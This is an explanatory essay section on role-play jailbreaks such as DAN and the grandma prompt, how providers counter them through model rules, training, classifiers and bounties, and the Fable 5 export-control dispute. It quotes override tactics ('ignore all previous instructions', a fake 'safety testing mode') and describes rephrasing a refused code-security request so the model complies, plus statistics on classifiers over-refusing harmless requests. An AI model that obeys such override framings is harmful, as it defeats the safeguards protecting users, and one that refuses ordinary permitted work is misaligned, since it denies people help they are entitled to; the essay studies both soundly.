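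Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block any request that does not look very clearly safe. This should make jailbreaks succeed less often against the product than against the bare model, but Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers also block harmless requests more often. A jailbreak success rate for the product is therefore hard to interpret without the rate at which harmless requests are blocked.

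A product's system prompt also affects how often jailbreaks work. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the same jailbreaks on seven small open models, changing only the system prompt. One automated jailbreak worked on 2% of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B when the model had no special instructions, and on 58% when the system prompt gave it a conscientious personality. Without a jailbreak, none of the personalities led to a harmful answer.

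The team also tried 15 ordinary role prompts from a public collection. The success rate was 14% without a role. It rose by 50 percentage points when the model played a philosophy tutor and fell by 10 when it played an engineer who optimizes code. Neither role was written as a jailbreak. The models tested are small and mostly old, so the size of these changes may not carry over to current products. But a developer who builds a tutoring app can't assume that its chatbot will refuse as reliably as the same model did when tested without a role.

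### The quality of the answers

A success rate can also make jailbreaks look more useful than they are, even when the grader does more than look for refusal phrases. Shen and colleagues required a response to answer the question, but the answer could still be bad. When they used a template from the Toxic community to ask about unexplained joint pain, the reply swore at the user, recommended painkillers and suggested chopping off the arms. Without a template, GPT-3.5 answered 60% of the health questions, and those answers were presumably more sensible.

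Tseng and colleagues tried to measure usefulness directly, but their grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was generous. In one of the screenplay tests, GPT-3.5 was asked what sort of content spreads fastest and how to use it to damage someone's reputation. It replied that striking and emotional content does well, mentioned social media and editing software, and ended with a reminder about ethics. Gemini wrote that the reply lacked specific tactics but gave it a 3, which is supposed to mean that it contains some useful information. With a jailbreak that didn't involve role-play, a reply about bribing an official received a 5 for advice most people could have thought of themselves, such as gaining the official's trust and keeping the arrangement secret.

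Other graders sometimes disagreed widely. In another test, three models graded the same reply to a DAN template that asked how to set up a convincing fake dating profile anonymously. One gave it a 1 because it read like privacy advice, another gave it a 4 because it could encourage deception, and Gemini gave it a 3. The models agreed more about which jailbreaks worked best overall, so Tseng's comparisons between templates are more reliable than the score of any single answer.

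The low end of the scale is also ambiguous. Gemma 2B, the smallest model in the study, got a 1 for 86.7% of its replies to DAN. Tseng's team calls this figure the model's refusal rate and concludes that the model is well trained rather than too weak to give useful answers. But a score of 1 also covers useless or mostly irrelevant replies, so the figure fits either explanation. The team also gives an example of a detailed harmful answer from Gemma about insurance fraud, but much of it only turns the question into a list of steps.

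A high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct either. Tseng and colleagues wrote their questions so that the answers could rest on verifiable facts, but their grading instructions mainly concern how detailed and usable a reply seems. The instructions mention accuracy only in the description of a 3 and don't require the grader to check facts, so a fluent but made-up answer could get a 5. This matters especially for DAN, because its template calls for made-up answers.

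## How providers have responded

Providers can respond to a jailbreak template through the model's written rules, its training, the filters around it, and decisions about who can use it. The rules come first, because a provider has to decide how the model should handle a request, such as one for a burglary scene, before training it to respond that way.

### OpenAI's rules for characters and stories

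In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to go along with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view. A character can therefore be biased, or certain that the Earth is flat.

Playing a character doesn't change the model's rules, though. Lower-ranked text must not influence how the model interprets a higher-ranked rule. OpenAI lists tactics that attempt this, including orders to ignore all previous instructions, warnings that thousands of people will die, clever readings of the Spec, and attempts to confuse the model "into role-playing a different persona". The model should generally refuse even to argue about how to interpret the rules.

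That covers most of DAN. DAN's points shouldn't work either, because another top-ranked rule forbids the model to pursue self-preservation.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a system message says that the model is in a "safety testing mode" and should ignore all safety policies. The user then asks for content that OpenAI bans outright, and the approved reply is a refusal. System messages outrank anything a developer or user can write, so if the claim fails there, it should also fail in a user's message, where the Developer Mode template puts it. OpenAI acknowledges that unrestricted models are useful for safety testing, but it doesn't want its public models to drop their restrictions because a message tells them to.

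Stories are harder. A user who asks for a burglary scene isn't contradicting anyone, so the ranking of sources has nothing to resolve and everything depends on OpenAI's rules about content. These have three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Effect of a fictional or professional setting |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | None, and the ban explicitly covers fiction |
| Restricted | Detailed steps for illegal or dangerous activities, private personal data | None, though the model may translate or summarize text the user supplies |
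| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore | Can make the content acceptable, for example in artistic, medical or historical contexts |

The tiers roughly separate depictions of harm from usable instructions. A gory passage in a war novel hurts nobody, so it can be acceptable in context. Working instructions stay restricted in any context, and OpenAI makes no exception even for historical questions, the setting that Time Bandit exploited. The model can still discuss the subject. For an illegal drug, for example, it may name the chemical components and the dangers but not the quantities, temperatures or times. By the same standard, a model playing the grandmother may talk about the napalm factory but must leave out the production steps.

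The sensitive tier is less clear. Artistic contexts can justify erotica, but when a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, the approved reply is not explicit. Asking for a story is evidently not enough to create an artistic context, and the rule includes no test for what would be enough.

In December 2025, OpenAI also began to restrict some role-play by age. According to its release notes, the model should refuse sexualized or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. This rule treats the role-play itself as the risk, even if it never produces a usable instruction. The notes on the next update, in August 2026, mention further guidance on teenagers and on false premises, but no change to the rules on personas.

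### Claims about the user

OpenAI gives claims about the real world more weight than stories. Its models should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailing how to carry them out. OpenAI concedes that a thief could misuse the list and calls this "not ideal". It regards such cases as misuse by the user rather than misbehavior by the model, and reserves the right to act against the user's account.

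The model also shouldn't ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse, because malicious users can lie and the question would mostly inconvenience honest ones.

OpenAI is stricter when a false claim would completely defeat the purpose of the rule. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate. The approved reply gives general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". A tailored message would be just as useful to an impostor, whereas a thief would gain little from a list of shoplifting methods without details. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, although OpenAI doesn't state it as a general principle.

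The intentions a user reveals also matter. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, the model should calculate it. If they add that they want to buy enough explosives to build one, the model should refuse, even though the arithmetic is the same. OpenAI reasons that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

This rule largely doesn't apply to fiction, because the criminal intent belongs to the villain and the user reveals none. The model then has to rely on the ban on detailed steps, which should be enough to stop it from giving a bomb recipe. But when the information is harmless by itself, like the volume of a sphere, the user's criminal intent would be the only reason to refuse, and a story can hide it. OpenAI's approach seems to accept that.

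### Ranked instructions or a stable character

Anthropic relies less on rules. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that the company generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment, as an employer trusts an experienced professional to work without a checklist. They wrote the document mainly for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI says it wrote the Model Spec mainly for humans, who can use it to argue about what the models should do.

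Anthropic's reasoning is partly about how training generalizes. Askell and Carlsmith imagine training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the user. By the same logic, a model that learns to refuse whenever it sees the name DAN might become wary of role-play in general. That would fit the behavior of the models that refused harmless questions inside old templates.

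The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 compares Claude to an actor who can take on other voices and personas while keeping the same underlying values. It says Claude should resist attempts to use role-play or hypotheticals to unsettle those values. Claude may also take a user's stated profession into account, while remembering that people sometimes invent one.

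Both approaches lead the model to refuse harmful requests made through DAN. OpenAI's ranking gives the user no authority to suspend the rules. Under Anthropic's approach, playing DAN doesn't require Claude to give up its values, so it can speak in DAN's voice and still decline.

The two approaches differ more on the retired locksmith. Ranking sources helps little there, because his biography contains no instruction to ignore anything. A stable character might help more, since it doesn't require the model to recognize an attempt to override something. But the model would have to keep its own character while playing another, and the experiments on the Assistant Axis showed that open models drift away from their default character in this situation.

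Templates can also exploit a model's judgment. The grandma prompt asks the chatbot to be kind to a bereaved person, and a model trained to care about people seems more open to that appeal than one following a fixed rule. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge the general problem. They write that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, and that rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious or where a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. The constitution therefore has a short list of hard constraints, including one against giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. Claude is supposed to follow them even if somebody has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

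OpenAI's objection to relying on the model's values is as much political as technical. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide which content to refuse, and people outside the company would have nothing specific to dispute. This is a good argument for publishing rules, but it isn't evidence that a model trained on them resists role-play better.

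Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and Anthropic warns that Claude won't always live up to the constitution. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, though OpenAI notes that scoring older models against newer rules exaggerates it slightly. The test covers everything from honesty to tone of voice with a small number of representative examples, so a model that scores 87% could resist jailbreak templates very well or very poorly.

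### Training on jailbreaks and lookalikes

The most obvious change to training is to collect jailbreaks, pair each one with a refusal and train the model on the pairs. WildJailbreak, a public dataset from 2024, has 262,000 prompts with responses, built from tactics found in logs of real users' conversations. It also includes harmless prompts with helpful responses, to reduce over-refusal. Without these, a model could learn, for instance, to refuse any prompt that mentions an evil twin.

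In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar results from only 2,400 examples, a dataset called LIS. Half are harmful prompts, and half are harmless prompts that look harmful. To make the harmless half, a language model rewrote existing prompts to look riskier until a safety classifier flagged them. A further check sent back any that had become harmful. The model then answered the harmless part of each prompt.

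For the harmful half, the team favored prompts that touch on many kinds of harm in few words:

score = safety-related features not yet covered ÷ number of words

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's hidden states into thousands of signals, some of which correspond to recognizable topics such as biological weapons. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked 8th. A 212-word prompt, written as if by a machine-learning expert assigned to design an algorithm that would justify violent protests, ranked 18,773rd.

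In the longer prompt, the user claims a professional purpose, and most of the words are background. Dividing by length therefore tends to exclude the kind of material found in role-play templates. Li and colleagues did this deliberately. Without the division, the selection favored long prompts, and the trained model resisted jailbreaks better but handled simple harmful questions worse. So a provider can't assume that a model trained on elaborate templates will also refuse the same requests when they are asked plainly.

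The results for a Llama 3.1 model show a second trade-off. The jailbreak column comes from one test collection, S-Eval, and the last two columns are averages over several:

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Unsafe answers overall | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 12.5% | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 7.3% | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 23.3% | 10.8% | 28.5% |

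The TRIDENT-Edge training dataset covers jailbreak tactics but contains no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model trained on it was the safest of those compared, but it also refused about half of the harmless test prompts. Researchers had designed those prompts to look suspicious, so its refusal rate would be much lower in ordinary use, although a novelist's request for help writing a villain can look suspicious too.

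LIS had the best balance overall, and training on it took about one hour on a single chip, compared with 289 hours for WildJailbreak. Its advantage against jailbreaks is less certain. When Qwen3.5 9B was the starting model, the version trained on LIS gave unsafe answers to 26.2% of the S-Eval jailbreaks, compared with 24.8% for WildJailbreak and 8.8% for TRIDENT-Edge. A provider mainly worried about templates might reasonably want more of them in the training data.

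Examples like these should help most against templates that people copy, such as DAN and AIM, and less against stories, which have no standard text. They also can't include templates that haven't been written yet.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Many templates rely on a conflict between instructions from different sources, so developers can also train models to handle that conflict instead of training against particular templates. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI generated conversations in which a lower-ranked message sometimes fits a higher-ranked instruction and sometimes contradicts it. They trained a model to follow the lower-ranked message when it fits and otherwise respond as if it weren't there.

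The Model Spec gives a harmless example of the intended result. A developer sets the model up as a math tutor that gives hints but never full solutions. A student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. In the approved reply, the model offers to work through the problem together and asks the student for the first step.

This training addresses the unrestricted character and the special mode, because both depend on a user's text overriding higher-ranking instructions. GPT-6 Astra withstood nearly all such attempts in OpenAI's tests. The training does little against prompts that use stories, sentimental roles or professional claims, because a model can rank every message correctly and still write the burglar's instructions unless it also applies the rule on content.

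### Making refusal harder to switch off

Coalson and Hong (2026) work on the refusal mechanism itself in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They start from the finding that removing a single direction from a model's hidden states can stop it from refusing. All six kinds of jailbreak they tested weakened this direction, by up to 83%. They call such a model fail-open, and they want one that keeps refusing even when this direction is suppressed.

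Their method repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and any found earlier, from the hidden states whenever the model reads a harmful training prompt.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, so that it has to find another way of doing so.

If a hidden state had only two numbers, (4, 3), and the first refusal direction were (1, 0), removing that direction would leave (0, 3), so any refusal would have to depend on the second number. After several rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse, and a jailbreak would have to suppress all of them. The training set pairs 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless ones with ordinary answers, including 200 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous.

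The attack success rate, averaged over the six attacks and five models, fell to 1.6%, with reductions of 90.3% to 97.3% depending on the model. The trained models still complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts. This matters because a method can easily lower the attack success rate by making models refuse more prompts, including harmless ones. One rival method reduced the average success rate on Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 72% to 30%.

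The low average is weaker evidence about role-play than about jailbreaks in general. One of the six attacks uses templates written by people, but these succeeded only 1.1% of the time on Llama 2 7B before any extra training, so there was little room for improvement. Much of that model's high initial attack success rate came from an automated search for text strings.

Extra refusal directions may not be enough against a persona. The model that Bosco and Srinivasan tested sometimes began with a refusal and then complied anyway, and several independent ways to refuse might not prevent that. But Coalson and Hong changed the model through training, while Bosco and Srinivasan edited its hidden states as it wrote, so the two methods could well behave differently.

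### Filters that read the request or the answer

All these measures still leave the decision whether to answer to the model that the template is meant to influence. A safeguard classifier moves part of that decision to a separate system.

An input classifier estimates how likely the user's message is to be a forbidden request, often taking the earlier conversation into account. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software blocks the message or withholds the reply. An output classifier does the same with the model's answer and can stop it partway through. Lowering the threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests.

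Input classifiers have more trouble with role-play than output classifiers do. A request for a burglary scene looks much like thousands of innocent requests, and it doesn't determine whether the reply will contain a working method. An output classifier checks the reply itself, so it can allow a scene in which the burglar fiddles with the lock until it clicks and stop one in which the burglar explains each step.

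A classifier that checks only the answer also doesn't receive the template's instructions to the chatbot to be DAN, stay in character and avoid apologizing. When ChatGPT replied as an evil confidant, it gave a wicked greeting and real lockpicking advice. An output classifier can ignore the greeting and judge the advice.

The filters available in 2023 did little to stop jailbreak templates. Shen and colleagues tested three filters on the templates they had collected. OpenAI's moderation endpoint reduced the average success rate by 0.091, the moderation model from the open-source project OpenChatKit by 0.030, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails by 0.019. An average template had a success rate of 0.685 on GPT-3.5 at the time, so most successful attacks still got through. This is probably partly because OpenAI's filter looked for things like hate, violence and sexual content, while Shen's questions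 also covered legal opinions and political lobbying.

Meta and Google have since released classifiers that anyone can download, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters of this type work well on attacks close to their training data but can become less effective as new attacks appear, and that widening their coverage tends to make them block more harmless requests. These classifiers are also optional. A company that builds an app on an open model can add one, but someone running the model at home has no reason to.

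Using a general-purpose language model as the judge doesn't fully solve this, because the judge has to infer the user's intent, which role-play prompts are written to disguise. Yin and colleagues therefore combine such a judge with a second check. One model reduces the request to a structured summary, another reconstructs the request from the summary alone, and a third compares the reconstruction with the original. If important content is missing from the reconstruction, it may have been hidden in the original request. The chatbot starts writing its reply while the checks run, but the user sees none of it until they finish.

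With Qwen2.5 72B as the checker, the success rate of a set of jailbreaks disguised as computer code fell from 0.152 to 0.001. On JBB, a more general collection, it fell from 0.293 to 0.100. This gap is roughly what one would expect from the design, because summarizing and rebuilding a prompt breaks up a request scattered through code but may leave a role-play prompt, which is ordinary, coherent prose, intact. Yin and colleagues say that such prompts often have no obvious structural oddities, so detecting them depends mostly on the judge.

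### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported a much larger effect than the 2023 filters had. The constitution here is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. Language models used this list to generate many example requests and answers, some in the style of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. The output classifier scores the answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off at any point.

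In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computing power.

The comparison with 2023 makes Anthropic's results look somewhat better than they should. Shen's team used 13 subjects and templates that real users had posted, while Anthropic used synthetic prompts and concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, especially chemical ones. A narrow subject is easier to define and to generate examples for, but it also means that the classifiers work across template families only within that subject. They should stop a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas whether it is playing a grandmother, a colonel or DAN, but they don't cover a villain's racist speech.

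The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), changes the output check to evaluate each answer together with the conversation, because an answer can look harmless in isolation but be harmful as a reply to a particular question. This closes a gap, but it also exposes the check to the role-play story again. The story should influence the classifier less than the chatbot, because the classifier isn't playing a helpful character, though it probably still has an effect sometimes.

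Reading every conversation in full would be expensive, so Anthropic put a cheap check in front of the expensive one:

average cost = cost of cheap check + share of messages passed on × cost of expensive check

In a hypothetical case where the compute-intensive check uses 100 units of computing power per message, the lighter one uses 1, and 2% of messages look suspicious enough to pass on, the average is 3 units instead of 100. Anthropic reported that its full system used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to apply the compute-intensive classifier to everything, and that it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

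Part of the saving comes from probes, small classifiers that read the chatbot's hidden states. They are especially promising against role-play. In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, most of the signal of harm remained at the request's tokens even when the model answered in character. A probe could detect that signal and block the reply even if the model doesn't refuse.

Small differences in false-alarm rates add up across a large service. Out of a million harmless messages, a filter with a 0.38% rate would wrongly block 3,800, and one with a 0.05% rate would wrongly block 500. Yin's system wrongly blocked 1.6% to 2.2% of the harmless requests in its tests, which would be 16,000 to 22,000 per million. The comparison is rough because the test requests weren't ordinary traffic. Still, a filter with a 2% false-alarm rate would be hard to apply to every conversation, which may be one reason companies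 limit their strictest filters to a few very dangerous subjects.

### Accounts, bounties and releases

Providers can also act against people who use the templates. OpenAI automatically monitors conversations for violations of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer cases to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It can also suspend accounts, as X can.

Account measures such as bans can in principle work against any template family, but the provider has to notice the attempt first. A user who pastes in the DAN prompt five times is easy to spot, but one who gets a single burglary scene with too much detail looks like a writer. Wrongly banning a user also does more damage than wrongly refusing a request. Banned users can often open another account, and nobody can ban people from using a model they have downloaded.

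Bug bounties recruit some jailbreak writers as testers. Before publishing its first classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, in effect a single template that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying and none succeeded, although that early version of the classifiers also refused far too many harmless requests. In a public demonstration of an improved version in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

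OpenAI ran a similar contest in July 2025, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological risks. A bounty gives the finder a reason to report a template privately instead of posting it on a forum. But sponsors pay for failures on the subjects they fear most, so these contests provide little evidence about variants of the grandma prompt on everyday subjects.

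The bluntest measure is to withhold a model from release. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The public can't use jailbreak templates on models it can't reach, but the pause doesn't affect models that are already available or those of other companies.

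## Telling misuse from ordinary fiction

Almost anything a provider does to stop role-play jailbreaks also affects people who use chatbots to write stories. There are many such users, judging by the largest public collections of chats.

### How much fiction people ask for

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected the dataset between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a website to users who agreed to have their chats published. Gupta's team used a language model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction, based on the start of each conversation. In a check against 300 conversations the team had labeled by hand, the model identified 94% of the fiction requests, and 97% of the conversations it marked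 as fiction were labeled correctly.

By this count, 34% of the conversations involved fiction. About half of those were fan fiction, and just over a quarter were sexually explicit.

A few very active people account for much of that 34%. 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and when the team kept one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1%. The 34% figure matters more for a filter that checks every message. The 7.1% figure is closer to the share of people a ban on role-play would affect, but it is probably too low, because someone who asks for a story once in ten chats would usually count as a non-fiction user.

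Neither figure describes ChatGPT users in general. The website required no account and belonged to a platform for machine-learning enthusiasts, and it may have attracted people who wanted explicit or forbidden content. The team also defined fiction broadly, as anything imaginative, speculative or not grounded in real-world facts, which could include some jailbreaks, since DAN is an invented character.

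Fiction also sets off automatic filters. WildChat marks a conversation as toxic if either of two detectors flags any message in it. This happened in 35% of the fiction conversations and, judging by the team's totals, about 7% of the rest. If the chat logs that Creo and colleagues studied resembled WildChat, many of the "jailbreak attempts" they found with similar software may have come from people writing erotica or violent scenes.

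Some of these writers behave like jailbreakers. One user had more than 30 similar conversations about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. The user kept pasting in the same long prompt with small changes, such as making Meredith's scarf magical. Gupta and colleagues found people who did this for months and suspect that many enjoyed getting endless versions of one story. Someone repairing a broken DAN template also sends long, slightly different versions of the same text, so a provider that treated this pattern as suspicious would flag the user writing about Meredith too.

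### The resemblance between jailbreaks and games

Shen and colleagues compared the meaning of the jailbreaks in their collection with that of the ordinary prompts. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and plotted the lists in two dimensions. Most jailbreaks appeared near a group of ordinary prompts that the software summarized as "game-player-user-story". The team read these ordinary prompts and found that many asked ChatGPT to play a virtual character. They concluded that detectors based on meaning would have trouble telling such prompts from jailbreaks.

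The map probably exaggerates how hard it is to tell jailbreaks from ordinary fiction. Reducing 384 numbers to two loses a lot of information, and the team did not build a detector to measure how often it would fail. The people who labeled a sample of the prompts agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks. A DAN template contains sentences that a dungeon adventure doesn't need, such as the one releasing DAN from OpenAI's rules, and a detector could learn to look for them.

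Prompts without such sentences, like a plain request for a burglary scene, are harder to classify because a novelist and a burglar could send the same text.

### Why a good detector still flags mostly harmless prompts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of role-play prompts are misuse, and that a detector catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 that are misuse and 1,980 of the 99,000 that are harmless. About two-thirds of the flagged prompts would be harmless, even though the detector would classify about 98% of all prompts correctly.

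In general:

harmless flags per correct flag = (share harmless × false-alarm rate) ÷ (share misuse × catch rate)

The result depends heavily on how common misuse is:

| Share of misuse (invented) | Correct flags per 100,000 prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 21 |

A test collection can easily make a detector look better than it will be in use. About 9% of the prompts that Shen's team collected were jailbreaks, which is close to the share in the first row, but the team searched places where people post jailbreaks. The share in everyday role-play could be far lower. A provider can't simply measure that share, because an accurate count would require a better detector than the one it has.

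The false alarms would also fall mostly on the heaviest users. If each harmless prompt has an independent 2% chance of being flagged, someone who sends 30 versions of a story has a 45% chance of getting at least one flag. In practice the versions are nearly identical, so most of these writers would probably never get a flag, while a few would get one almost every time. This is a good reason not to suspend accounts based on how many flags they have.

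### Villains who are bad at being villains

A chatbot can also agree to play a villain and do it badly, which a count of refusals would miss. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay, which contains 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* is at the top level, and Joffrey, the cruel boy king from *Game of Thrones*, is at the bottom. Each model received a description of the character and the scene, and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor.

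A language model then listed the moments when the character acted out of character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

score = 5 − 0.5 × sum of the ratings − 0.1 × highest rating + 0.15 × number of turns

The last term makes up for the fact that a character who speaks more has more chances to slip. With two lapses, rated 2 and 1, in four turns, a character would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 3.9. The averages across all the models were:

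| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists, who put themselves first | 2.71 |
| Villains, who want to do harm | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between the second and third rows, so the models seem to have more trouble with selfishness than with evil as such. When they played schemers, they often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a manipulative fairy queen tries to talk her way into a paranoid king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 had the two rulers trade insults and threats.

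Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were among the villains' most heavily penalized traits. Claude models, which the team considers strongly safety-trained, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than any Claude model. Loyalty in moral paragons drew a slightly higher average penalty (3.43) than cruelty in villains (3.33), though nobody trains chatbots to avoid loyalty. The team also didn't compare any model before and after safety training. Schemers may be harder to write because the writer has to track both what they want and what they pretend to want. The gap between heroes and villains looks real, but it's still unclear how much of it comes from safety training.

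The evidence is stronger that an attempt to restore refusals can damage harmless role-play. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited the models' hidden states to reverse the effect of a scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Gemma's refusals of harmful requests also rose, by 74.6 points, so the edit seems to have made it refuse nearly everything.

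No provider has to use that edit, and other methods, such as Coalson and Hong's training, have done less damage. Still, Gemma would have looked like the best result in the experiment if the team had tested only harmful requests. Lu and colleagues' activation capping should be tested similarly, because their tests of the models' abilities don't show whether a capped model can still play a convincing villain.

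### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Misuse can be just as hard to tell from legitimate use when the prompt contains no fiction. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models over a reported jailbreak that apparently consisted mainly of asking for help with buggy code.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefense. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

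The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work and argued that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

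Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and previously known, and the jailbreak as narrow. It argued that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tested could do the same, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

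Testing a repair and exploiting a flaw can involve the same code, because one way to check that a repair works is to try the attack and see whether it still succeeds. A filter that reads only the request can therefore mistake an attacker for a programmer who wants bugs fixed.

A government official described something more serious, telling reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable. It also quoted a source close to Anthropic, who said that officials gave no details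 in their first call and only asked for Fable to be withdrawn within 90 minutes. A White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic's side has the better evidence on the technical question. Moussouris had read the report and described what the researchers did, while the officials mostly spoke anonymously and gave no example of a dangerous answer. But the report may not have been the government's only reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points to a separate worry that China might get hold of Mythos.

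The government let a group of US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable was back the next day. According to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with US interests.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could spot the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment might get much the same help from Opus. Adding the classifier may have been a sensible way to get Fable back online, but it seems unlikely to have made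 anyone much safer.

### When blocking is worth the cost

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for blocking some requests it believes are harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A provider that wants to keep people from learning how to open bank vaults could also block questions about padlocks, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter yields only advice on padlocks. The margin for Fable was the largest Anthropic had ever used, and the company considers all the Fable jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor in this sense. People also copy templates that work, so a template that a strict filter stops early may never reach a forum.

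The margin consists of other people's legitimate requests, though. Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while attackers keep working, and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the export controls, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic later decided that it had also blocked too much in biology. In August it changed Fable's safeguards so that about 85% fewer biology questions went to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change benefited users such as those who wanted help reading lab results or understanding symptoms.

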